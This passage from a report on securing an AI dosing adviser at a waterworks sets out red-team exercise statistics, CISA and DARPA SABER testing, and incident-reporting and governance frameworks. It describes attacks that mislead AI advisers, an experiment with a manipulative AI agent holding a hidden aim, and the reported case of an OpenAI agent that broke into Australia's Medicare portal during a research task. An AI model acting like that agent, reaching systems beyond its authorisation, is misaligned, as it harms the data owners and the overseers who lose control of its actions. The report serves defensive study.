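and each "then" matters. The 40% came from operators whose screens were truthful, and the 5% from an inspector who fed the interlock a truthful signal. The rewired interlock would still pass that inspection, because it does start the standby pump when it receives a low reading. Fan and colleagues found the same assumption in research. Even among the few attack studies that include people, most test the person and the AI as though neither affected the other.

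Accurate averages don't solve the problem either. Suppose one attack in ten uses the shared sensor. Averaged over all attacks, operators accept 45% of bad proposals and the interlock fails 14.5% of the time. Multiplying 30% by both rates gives a loss rate of 2.0%, but the true rate is 3.2%, because the interlock tends to fail in the same attacks that fool the operator. An attacker who learns about the wiring will use the shared sensor every time, so the works should plan for a 27% loss rate and report each scenario separately.

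### How many exercises are enough

Suppose the works runs 60 exercises of one scenario and has no losses. If the true loss rate is p, the chance of 60 clean runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The 60 exercises are consistent with a system that fails to stop one attack in 20. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

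| Exercises with no loss | 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 498 | 0.6% |

Confirming the 0.6% from the first calculation would take about 500 exercises without a loss. One loss in 300 exercises would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The table also assumes that exercises are independent, which is unlikely when the same few people keep taking part. If six operators do ten exercises each, and results from the same person are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), a standard correction reduces the 60 exercises to the equivalent of about 21 and raises the bound to 13%. Even research laboratories that can recruit students seldom reach the numbers in the lower rows. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports on 92 people, mostly engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They worked in four groups of 23, and even with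 no failures, a group of that size would support a bound no lower than 12%.

Few waterworks can run 300 exercises, but a few are likely to reveal a large problem. If the loss rate is 27%, ten exercises have a 96% chance of producing at least one loss. The waterworks might find the rewired interlock even faster with a test that needs no operators. In an afternoon, a technician can send one false signal from the main sensor in a test setup and record every device that accepts it as real.

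For smaller risks, the works can start each exercise at the point where the AI has already been fooled. Software can run thousands of attacks on a copy of the adviser overnight and keep those that succeed. Operators then face only these, so they don't spend an hour on an attack that the model would have resisted. If attacks mislead the adviser 30% of the time, 60 such exercises without a loss support an overall bound of 1.5% instead of 4.9%, and 89 support 1%. But the 30% may be too low. If a more patient attacker could mislead the adviser 90% of the time, the same 60 exercises would support a bound of only 4.4%.

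Testers can also learn more from each run by recording how close the chlorine level came to the limit. Ten runs in which chlorine never fell below 0.7 are more reassuring than ten in which it fell to 0.51, although all twenty count as passes. Pooling results from several waterworks with the same adviser also helps if their layouts and crews are similar. If the works can't afford enough runs to bring the bound low enough, it should publish the bound it has and spend the remaining money on a physical limit, such as the smaller pump.

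### Tests by CISA and others

In August 2026, CISA published a rare account of two of its own red-team tests. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes how the testers used deceptive emails to get into a water organisation and a government one. At the water organisation, three people clicked a malicious link, and defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, the testers reached sensitive business systems and nobody stopped them. Its security staff had received alerts about the intrusion, but thousands of false positives obscured them.

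Because the water organisation had stopped the attack early, CISA used the same shortcut as the waterworks. Insiders who knew about the test gave the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The team then reached a gateway computer in the buffer zone in front of the plant network, where defenders again detected and isolated it. According to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the methods at the two organisations were nearly identical, which makes the comparison fairer. But one test at each is too little evidence to rank water utilities above government offices, and the testers didn't compromise an AI or falsify any plant data.

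Older simulations have exposed staff to false data. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, nurses looked after three simulated patients while an attacker took over one vital-signs monitor after another. The monitors showed dangerously low blood pressure, but what the patients said contradicted them. In a training session described in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, two operators did five minutes of ordinary work before false data arrived from a power company's stations. They had to notice it, contact the company and find the source. Both simulations gave staff another source to consult, either a patient or a phone call, and a waterworks exercise should provide the hand test for the same purpose. Neither simulation had an AI adviser between the false data and the staff.

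Published exercises in which plant operators face a compromised AI are hard to find, though suitable facilities exist. Idaho National Laboratory has a replica of a cooling system for spent nuclear fuel, where operators and decision makers face attacks in controlled conditions. The largest exercises serve another purpose. GridEx, a North American power-grid exercise, was designed to stress crisis response and recovery plans. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, according to the American Public Power Association (2025), but they shared one scenario and so can't be counted as independent trials.

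An online experiment comes closer to the compromised adviser. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw disclosures that explained the agent's manipulative tactics as it used them. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's aim than the others' did, and they rated the agent as more biased and less reliable. That distrust was warranted, but both groups dealt with a manipulative agent, so the result doesn't show whether the disclosures would also turn people against honest advice. Runs without an attack would test this.

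### SABER

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, runs SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to test AI under attack in the field. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have usually tested attacks on AI in controlled conditions, which leaves the risks on a battlefield "largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected sensors, data links and surroundings.

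*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two nine-month exercises. In one, a red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle crossing difficult terrain. In the other, it tries to make a drone's missions fail. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team can combine physical objects, jamming, computer intrusion and altered inputs, as long as the harm comes through the AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment lasts at least seven days and that the red team's knowledge of its target will range from complete to almost none. Effects on a human supervisor's decisions also count. The programme excludes large language models and work to improve the defences.

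The programme scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, and T and C are also 0.5, then R is 2 with equal weights. The goal for the fourth experiment is to raise R by 40%, in this example to 2.8. The red team could do that by cutting T and C by 43% each, without slowing the vehicle any further.

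R is therefore a sensible way to track whether a red team is improving, but P is more useful to an owner who wants to know how well the vehicle copes. The formula also has no separate term for the human supervisor, so a fall in R or P wouldn't show whether the person had helped. For the drone, the presentation lists the mission failure rate as performance under attack. Taken literally, this would give a better attack a worse score.

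SABER is still more useful as a design than as evidence. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. DARPA doesn't seem to have released results from either exercise, and it must approve anything contractors publish. A waterworks can still copy the design by measuring what happens to the water, varying what the attackers know, and repeating the exercise.

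### Could a test prove the sociotechnical view wrong?

A sceptic might object that sociotechnical security is too vague to test, because after any incident somebody can blame the interaction between people and machines. This is a fair criticism of some of what the field's supporters say. No exercise can refute the claim that "security is an emergent property", because it is a definition, and nobody can check whether a company has followed the advice to "consider the whole system".

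Other claims predict what an exercise will show, and could turn out to be false.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying separately measured rates underestimates losses | Run the same attacks from start to finish | The two figures agree, even for attacks on a shared sensor |
| Most of these attacks would still work against a perfect model | Let an engineer supply the best advice that the AI's inputs allow | Losses almost disappear |
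| An independent measurement protects better than a second opinion based on the same screen | Give some crews a hand test and others a second operator | Both groups have losses equally often |
| The control map includes the important routes | Bring in a red team that hasn't seen the map | The team causes losses by routes that are missing from it |

Testing the claim about shared causes takes fairly few participants because the predicted difference is large. If operators accept 40% of bad proposals when their screen is truthful and 90% when it relies on the same false sensor as the AI, an experiment with fewer than 20 operators in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a new screen layout lowers acceptance from 40% to 30%, an experiment would need over 350 operators in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. Small improvements in how people and machines work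 together may therefore remain unproven for a long time, and companies that sell them should say so.

The sceptic is also right that the methods are immature. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* says research is still needed on how to measure the manipulation of attention and trust. Until that research is done, the chlorine level at the end of an exercise is better evidence than the operator's answers to a questionnaire about trust. The choice of scenarios can also decide the result in advance. If the works tests only routes that bypass the model, the model will look unimportant, so the outside red team should choose some of the attacks.

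### Deceiving staff

Warning people about an attack makes detection seem easier than it is, because they will look for it. Some of CISA's tests therefore begin without notice. Its team imitates a foreign state's hackers for a long period, measures how long it can stay on the network, and then works openly with the organisation. The waterworks can get most of this benefit with less deception by telling operators at the training screen that they are in an exercise, but not which runs contain an attack.

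The works can ask staff once a year to consent to unannounced tests, such as the false laboratory call, without giving dates, and let people decline. Testers should never falsify readings in the live plant. If a tester poses as the laboratory, someone else should sit in the control room, ready to stop any change before it reaches the pump. A staff representative should read the scenarios beforehand, and they should leave out cruel pretexts, such as an accident in the operator's family.

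Testers may also see more than they need to. In its test of the government organisation, CISA's team read the security staff's emails and could see that the staff were not responding to the alerts. The works should agree with its testers beforehand which messages they may open and when they must delete any copies.

The debriefing should take place at the end of the same shift. Operators who accepted the bad advice should hear how many colleagues did the same. As with planted requests, managers shouldn't use the results to judge performance, or operators will learn to hide their doubts and near misses, which are the most useful things an exercise can reveal.

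Surprise tests create a security problem because somebody could phone the control room during a real attack and say it is only a drill. Operators should treat every alarm as real until they have called back one of two named people, and those two should keep the exercise calendar on paper.

### When results go out of date

A test result applies only to the version of the model, the sensor layout and the people tested. Suppose the supplier's next update reduces the share of attacks that mislead the adviser from 30% to 15%. The new version also writes more convincing reasons, so operators accept 80% of its bad proposals instead of 40%. Bad advice gets past the operator in 12% of attacks both before the update (0.30 × 0.40) and after it (0.15 × 0.80), so the town is no safer even though the supplier can truthfully advertise a model that is twice as robust.

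After an update, the works should therefore repeat the automated attacks overnight and then run about ten exercises with operators. After any change to the wiring, a technician should repeat the false-signal test, which would have caught the temporary fix to the interlock on the day somebody made it. New operators should go through the main scenarios before they work a shift alone.

Repeating a scenario with the same crew can make test results look better than they should. An operator who has already met the false 1.0 three times will spot it in the fourth exercise without having become better at spotting false notes in general. Testers need fresh versions of each scenario and should keep a few that nobody at the works has seen. Attackers also learn, so a pass from two years ago is weak evidence even if nothing at the works has changed.

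Weekly updates would make this schedule impossible. The works could instead accept four ordinary updates a year and test each one fully before using it. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the works would install it after the overnight tests and run hand tests every hour until the operators have finished their exercises.

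## Assigning responsibilities and writing the security framework

Somebody has to repeat the tests after every update and send the false signal again after every change to the wiring. If nobody at the waterworks is assigned this job, the tests will probably lapse within a year without anyone deciding to drop them. A written security framework records what the waterworks protects, who does each task, and how an outsider could check that it was done.

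### What to write down

The document needs nine parts, which the table fills in for the waterworks. (All the waterworks details and figures in this section are invented.)

| Part | What the works writes | Owner | Evidence that would show it done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | People fall ill from the water, or the town has none. Chlorine must stay between 0.5 and 2.0 | Works manager | Minutes of a yearly review with the health authority |
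| Map of links | The eight links, plus any AI tools that staff use without approval | Control engineer | A walk round the works that found nothing missing from the map |
| Limits on the AI's authority | The adviser proposes doses and has no connection to the pump | Control engineer | A record of a command sent from the adviser's computer that failed to reach the pump |
| Protections | One or more for each link | The owner of each link | The quick checks in the next table |
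| Tests | False signals, overnight attacks on the model, exercises with operators | Operations manager | Results that state the model version, the number of runs and the upper bound on the loss rate |
| Monitoring | A hand test every two hours, compared with the adviser's estimate | Operator on shift | The paper log, with the action taken whenever the gap passed 0.2 |
| Incident response | Who switches off what, who calls whom, which records to save | Works manager | Times from the last drill, from first sign to safe dose |
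| Fallback | A dial, a test kit, a printed dose table and trained people | Operations manager | The date of each operator's last shift without the adviser |
| Changes that reopen the analysis | New model, wiring, staff, contractor or water source | Works manager | A dated list of changes and what the works re-examined after each |

The evidence should show a result, because having a written policy doesn't mean that anyone follows it. The works may well have had a rule that contractors lose their logins when they leave. A monthly comparison of open accounts with current contracts would have revealed the account that stayed open.

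Links are the easiest part to neglect because each one joins two groups of people, and each group can reasonably assume that the other looks after it. At the waterworks, the maintenance office regarded the notes form as paperwork, and the control engineer regarded the adviser as the supplier's product. Each link should therefore have an owner who can disconnect it without asking permission.

| Link | Main protection | Owner | Quick check |
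|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors to AI | Locked cabinets and a separate sensor at the tank outlet | Control engineer | Open a cabinet and see whether anyone responds |
| Notes to AI | A technician's own measurement before any correction | Maintenance manager | File a false correction on a test copy and see whether the estimate moves |
| AI to operator | The last hand test and calibration, shown above the AI's reason | Operations manager | Ask an operator to find the calibration date |
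| Operator to AI | A review of acceptances and rejections before the supplier trains on them | Control engineer | Ask the supplier which records it last used |
| Operator to pump | A pump that cannot deliver a dangerous dose quickly | Control engineer | Request too high a dose while the pump is isolated |
| Sensors to operator | Hand tests | Operations manager | Compare the screen with a fresh test |
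| Supplier to AI | Signed updates and a week's trial | Control engineer | Offer a test copy an unsigned file |
| Colleagues to operator | The call-back rule and a paper phone list | Operations manager | Make an agreed test call |

The map will also omit anything its author was not told about. Thapa and colleagues use the term shadow AI for AI tools that staff use without approval or records. An operator who asks a public chatbot how much chlorine to add in a storm has created a ninth link, and may also have sent the plant's readings to an outside server. A ban alone tends to hide such use. Thapa and colleagues recommend offering an approved tool that keeps logs, which gives staff less reason to use unapproved ones.

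Small changes are the most likely to be missed when applying the last row of the first table. The technician who wired the interlock to the main sensor would have called the work a repair. A workable rule is to reopen the analysis whenever a change adds a link, changes what passes along an existing one, or makes two protections depend on the same thing. Reopening the analysis takes an hour for a new login and perhaps a week for a new model.

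### What the supplier must disclose

The works can't inspect the adviser's training data or the supplier's network, so it has to get that information through its contract. Before buying, it should ask which language model the adviser uses, who makes it, which outside services the adviser depends on and who can change each of them. The answers form a list called an AI bill of materials. Thapa and colleagues report that the tools for producing one are still immature, so the first list may have gaps. Even a complete list shows where the parts came from but gives little indication of how they will behave in this plant.

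With each update, the supplier should state what changed, include its test results and explain how to return to the previous version. The works should keep its own copies of the last two versions in case it needs one while the supplier's systems are down. The contract should also specify whether the supplier may train on the operators' decisions and which of its staff and subcontractors can access the adviser.

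A town of 60,000 people has little bargaining power, and a large supplier may refuse some of its requests. Several towns can negotiate together. If the supplier still withholds information, the works can set tighter physical limits, since a cap on the pump is equally effective whether or not the supplier explains its model.

### Who may update the adviser or switch it off

Any operator should be able to switch the adviser off at any time without permission. Suppose chlorine stops entering the tank and the standby pump also fails. After the alarm at 0.7, the operator has about 121 minutes before the chlorine level falls to 0.5 and the water becomes unsafe. Testing by hand takes 10 minutes, deciding takes 5, and walking to the pump and setting the dial takes 20, for a total of 35 minutes. If the operator must also spend 90 minutes reaching a manager for approval, the total is 125 minutes, which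 is too late. Thapa and colleagues include escalation and approval in the time from detection to containment, and here they take up most of it.

Switching the adviser back on should be harder than switching it off. The control engineer and the operations manager should both have to agree, after someone has found the cause of the problem and the adviser has given correct doses for a set of saved readings. The control engineer alone may install an ordinary update once it has passed its tests. For an urgent fix that has had only the overnight tests, the works manager should also have to agree.

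The supplier may stop the adviser remotely if it suspects tampering. The display must then go blank and sound an alarm, because an operator could mistake a frozen proposal for a current one. An attacker could exploit these permissive rules by tricking staff into switching off an adviser that is working properly. If operators are practised at manual dosing, this would mean one shift of dosing by hand, which is much less harmful than a bad dose could be.

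### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

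| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 September to about 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it about four days later.

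The known damage was small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or had set up continuing access. The clearest effect of the late notice is that Services Australia unknowingly left a weakness open for 83 days. Someone else could have found the same way in during that time, though none of these accounts describes a second intruder.

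Wider checks started late as well. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, counted three other government systems as potentially compromised. At the end of September, more than three months after the breach, the government ordered departments to urgently review their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). After that long, the logs investigators need may no longer exist.

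Australia's prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, with time limits, of both cyber incidents and AI systems that misbehave.

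Requiring OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of documenting it would have saved Australia only about 26 of the 92 days. Only better monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened the 54 days before it documented the breach. Most of the last nine days came from a poorly chosen inbox and slow escalation inside the government, which a named contact reachable by phone could have avoided.

The review also found that the government's incident procedures were well designed and tested for malicious activity but were not built to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials weren't sure how novel this one was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. The waterworks can avoid this problem by starting its incident plan when the adviser does something unexpected, before anyone knows whether an attacker, a fault or the AI itself is responsible.

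Australia's AI rules are likely to tighten. In November the government announced an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans "significant penalties". The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up an Australian task force to help prevent another such hack.

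### Who tells whom at the waterworks

A tank that gets no chlorine becomes unsafe in 2.8 hours, so an email that waits 36 hours would be too late to help the waterworks. The contract should require the supplier to phone the control room within an hour of suspecting that someone has tampered with the model, an update or the works' data. Once the operator has called back to verify the caller, the supplier states which version is affected, when the trouble may have started and whether to switch the adviser off. The supplier sends a written account within a day.

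A duty to report suspicions will produce false alarms. If the supplier raises one a month and staff dose manually for a shift each time, that affects 12 of the year's 1,095 shifts, or about 1%, and also gives staff practice at manual dosing.

The works also has to notify the supplier of problems. An operator who finds a false note tells the works manager at once and the supplier before the shift ends. The supplier then warns every other customer with the same adviser, because the same attack may work in other towns. If chlorine leaves the safe range, the works manager calls the health authority immediately, whatever the cause.

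The operator should save the evidence before anyone repairs anything. Thapa and colleagues point out that ordinary incident plans leave out details that matter in an AI incident, such as the model version, the text the model read and the permissions it had. At the works, this means copying the maintenance notes, the proposals and the sensor readings before restarting the adviser.

### Published frameworks compared

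No published framework can replace this document, but several can help its author notice what is missing.

Thapa and colleagues' August 2026 framework for critical infrastructure organises risk by five "dynamics": new capabilities for attackers and defenders, ways in through data and suppliers, spread from system to system, loss of real control, and the organisation's capacity to respond. It also proposes five criteria for judging a safeguard: the time from detection to containment, explanations, resistance to attack, the supply chain, and incident response. An explanation has to help an operator choose between trusting the AI, escalating, overriding it and switching to a fallback. Resistance to attack has to hold when an attacker combines several methods.

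The evidence is uneven, as Thapa and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 226 sources they kept, 157 concern new capabilities and only 23 concern how failures spread between systems (a source can count towards several dynamics). The advice about these cascades therefore has the least research behind it, even though they could do the most damage.

The 4C framework in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (February 2026) suits the agent in the waterworks' office better than the dosing adviser. Its four layers are Core (the software, memory and permissions an agent runs on), Connection (who it communicates with and trusts), Cognition (its beliefs and goals) and Compliance (the rules it must follow and the records that show who authorised what).

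The framework includes a threat that would be easy to miss, in which an agent stores a false statement in memory and keeps using it after the original has gone. If the office agent has stored the claim that the sensor reads 0.4 too low, deleting the contractor's note will not remove the error, so the incident plan has to include checking the agent's memory. The framework also treats it as a warning sign when several agents repeat a claim that none has verified, which would stop the works from mistaking repetition for confirmation.

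Kioskli, Ramfos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing AI System Security*, extend risk management methods from NIST and from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by adding profiles of the people involved. A chatbot would interview defenders about their skills and priorities. Cyber exercises and interviews would supply data for "digital clones", models that imitate attackers. The profiles draw on a behavioural model in which

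likelihood of an act = motivation × ability × trigger

Suppose the dismissed contractor scores 0.9 for motivation, 1 for ability and 0.5 for trigger, which gives a product of 0.45. Closing the login might cut ability to 0.1 and the product to 0.045. The works can therefore reduce a threat without changing the attacker's motivation. The scores are guesses, though, and they are hard to check because real attackers rarely agree to be interviewed.

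NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, groups AI risk management under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt a general framework to a particular use. It published a profile for generative AI in 2024 and, in December 2025, a preliminary draft of one that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. These documents describe outcomes, and each organisation decides how to reach them and who is responsible.

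The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025 and voluntary, is more specific about responsibility. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data, and it indicates which apply to developers, to the organisations that operate a system and to those that control its data. It later became the basis of a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223. An industrial plant without a lawyer could use the code as a first draft of its contract with the supplier.

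| Framework | Most useful for | What the works still has to add | Tested in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thapa and colleagues | Tracing how trouble enters, spreads and outlasts the response | Owners and physical limits | No trial reported |
| *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* | AI agents that have memory or work with other agents | Measurements and owners | No, it is conceptual |
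| Kioskli and colleagues | Attackers' motives and defenders' skills | Physical limits and fallback | Validation only planned |
| NIST's AI framework and profiles | A broad checklist of outcomes | Owners, methods and physical limits | In use, but no trial of its effect on losses seems to exist |
| UK code of practice | Dividing duties between supplier and operator | Physical limits and checks on what operators believe | No trial of its effect on losses seems to exist |

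Adoption is some evidence that a framework is practical, but it doesn't show that the framework reduces losses. Real losses are too rare to test this quickly, so a fair trial would give a framework to some waterworks and not to others, then compare how both groups perform in the same exercises. Until someone runs such a trial, a waterworks should choose among these documents by the gaps they help it find.

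### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this law for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where relevant, this must include measures against poisoned data or models and against inputs designed to mislead the model. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

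These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water. An adviser whose mistakes can make people ill appears to be such a component, but it only recommends doses, so a waterworks in the EU should take legal advice on whether it counts. For AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

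Technical standards are late too. A supplier that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. A works that signs a contract now should write the duties into it instead of waiting for the standards.

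A waterworks could also meet the wording of Article 14 with a clear display and a stop button, and still fail to keep its water safe because a false reading gave the operator no reason to press the button. A 2025 study with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security treats human oversight itself as an asset to protect.

### Can a broad framework leave nobody responsible?

Critics of broad frameworks rightly object that if security belongs to the whole system, everyone can blame someone else. Thapa and colleagues describe the same problem in organisations that have to reconcile separate frameworks for cybersecurity, safety, privacy, purchasing and AI. These frameworks use different terms and divide duties differently, so it can remain unclear who approves an update, who may order the fallback and who reports an incident.

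Giving each item a single owner largely fixes this. To check that it has worked, the works can have an outsider pick a link at random and ask three employees who owns it. If they give three different answers, the link has no owner in practice, even if the document names one. The owner also needs a budget and the power to cut the link. Otherwise they will be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

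But dividing a job among owners can recreate the original problem. On the conventional coal panel, groups with one task each made extra work for one another and did worse than the men who shared the whole job. Coal mining differs greatly from securing an AI, but the comparison is a reason to make the works manager accountable for the losses themselves, whichever part failed. The owners should also meet once a month and follow one scenario together from the first false input to the tap, so that each learns what the others depend on.

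### A minimum version for a small operator

Workload is the other common objection. A town with one technician can't maintain nine sets of evidence, and if it tries, it may neglect its passwords. The technician can cover the most important points on a single sheet of paper.

1. Write down the losses, the safe chlorine range and everything that can reach the pump or mislead the person who sets it (3 hours).
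2. Take the controllers off the internet, replace default passwords and close old accounts (8 hours).
3. Confirm with the supplier that the AI only advises and that free text can't change a dose (2 hours).
4. Fit a pump too small to overdose the water quickly, and a low-chlorine alarm with its own sensor (8 hours, plus the equipment).
5. Put the supplier's and the laboratory's numbers on the wall, and call back before acting on any call (1 hour).
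6. Test the water by hand twice a day, write the result beside the adviser's estimate, and switch the adviser off if they differ by more than 0.2.
7. Run the plant without the adviser for one day every three months.
8. Reread the sheet after any change, and at least once a year.

The first five steps take 22 hours, or about three working days. The hand tests take around ten hours a month, and a careful plant would do many of them anyway. The tests can be up to 12 hours apart, so the technician could easily miss a fall in chlorine that takes less than three hours. The separate alarm in step 4 is therefore the last thing to cut from the budget.

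One technician can't provide a second opinion or be on duty every day. Neighbouring towns can agree to cover for each other, and a technician from the next town can give the second approval for switching the adviser back on. The towns should include each other's staff in their practice days, because a stand-in who has never dosed by hand may be unable to take over when the adviser is off.

This version leaves out attacks on the model, exercises with outside testers and most checks on the supplier. Small towns can share that work if they use the same adviser. Suppose a full analysis takes 200 hours, 160 on the adviser and 40 on the local plant. If 50 towns split the work on the adviser, each spends about 43 hours. The supplier or a regional water association could lead the work, but the towns should choose the testers so that the supplier isn't testing its own product.

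A town that can't manage even the eight steps should do without the adviser for now and set doses from the printed table. The nine agencies similarly advise considering established technology before adding AI to a plant.
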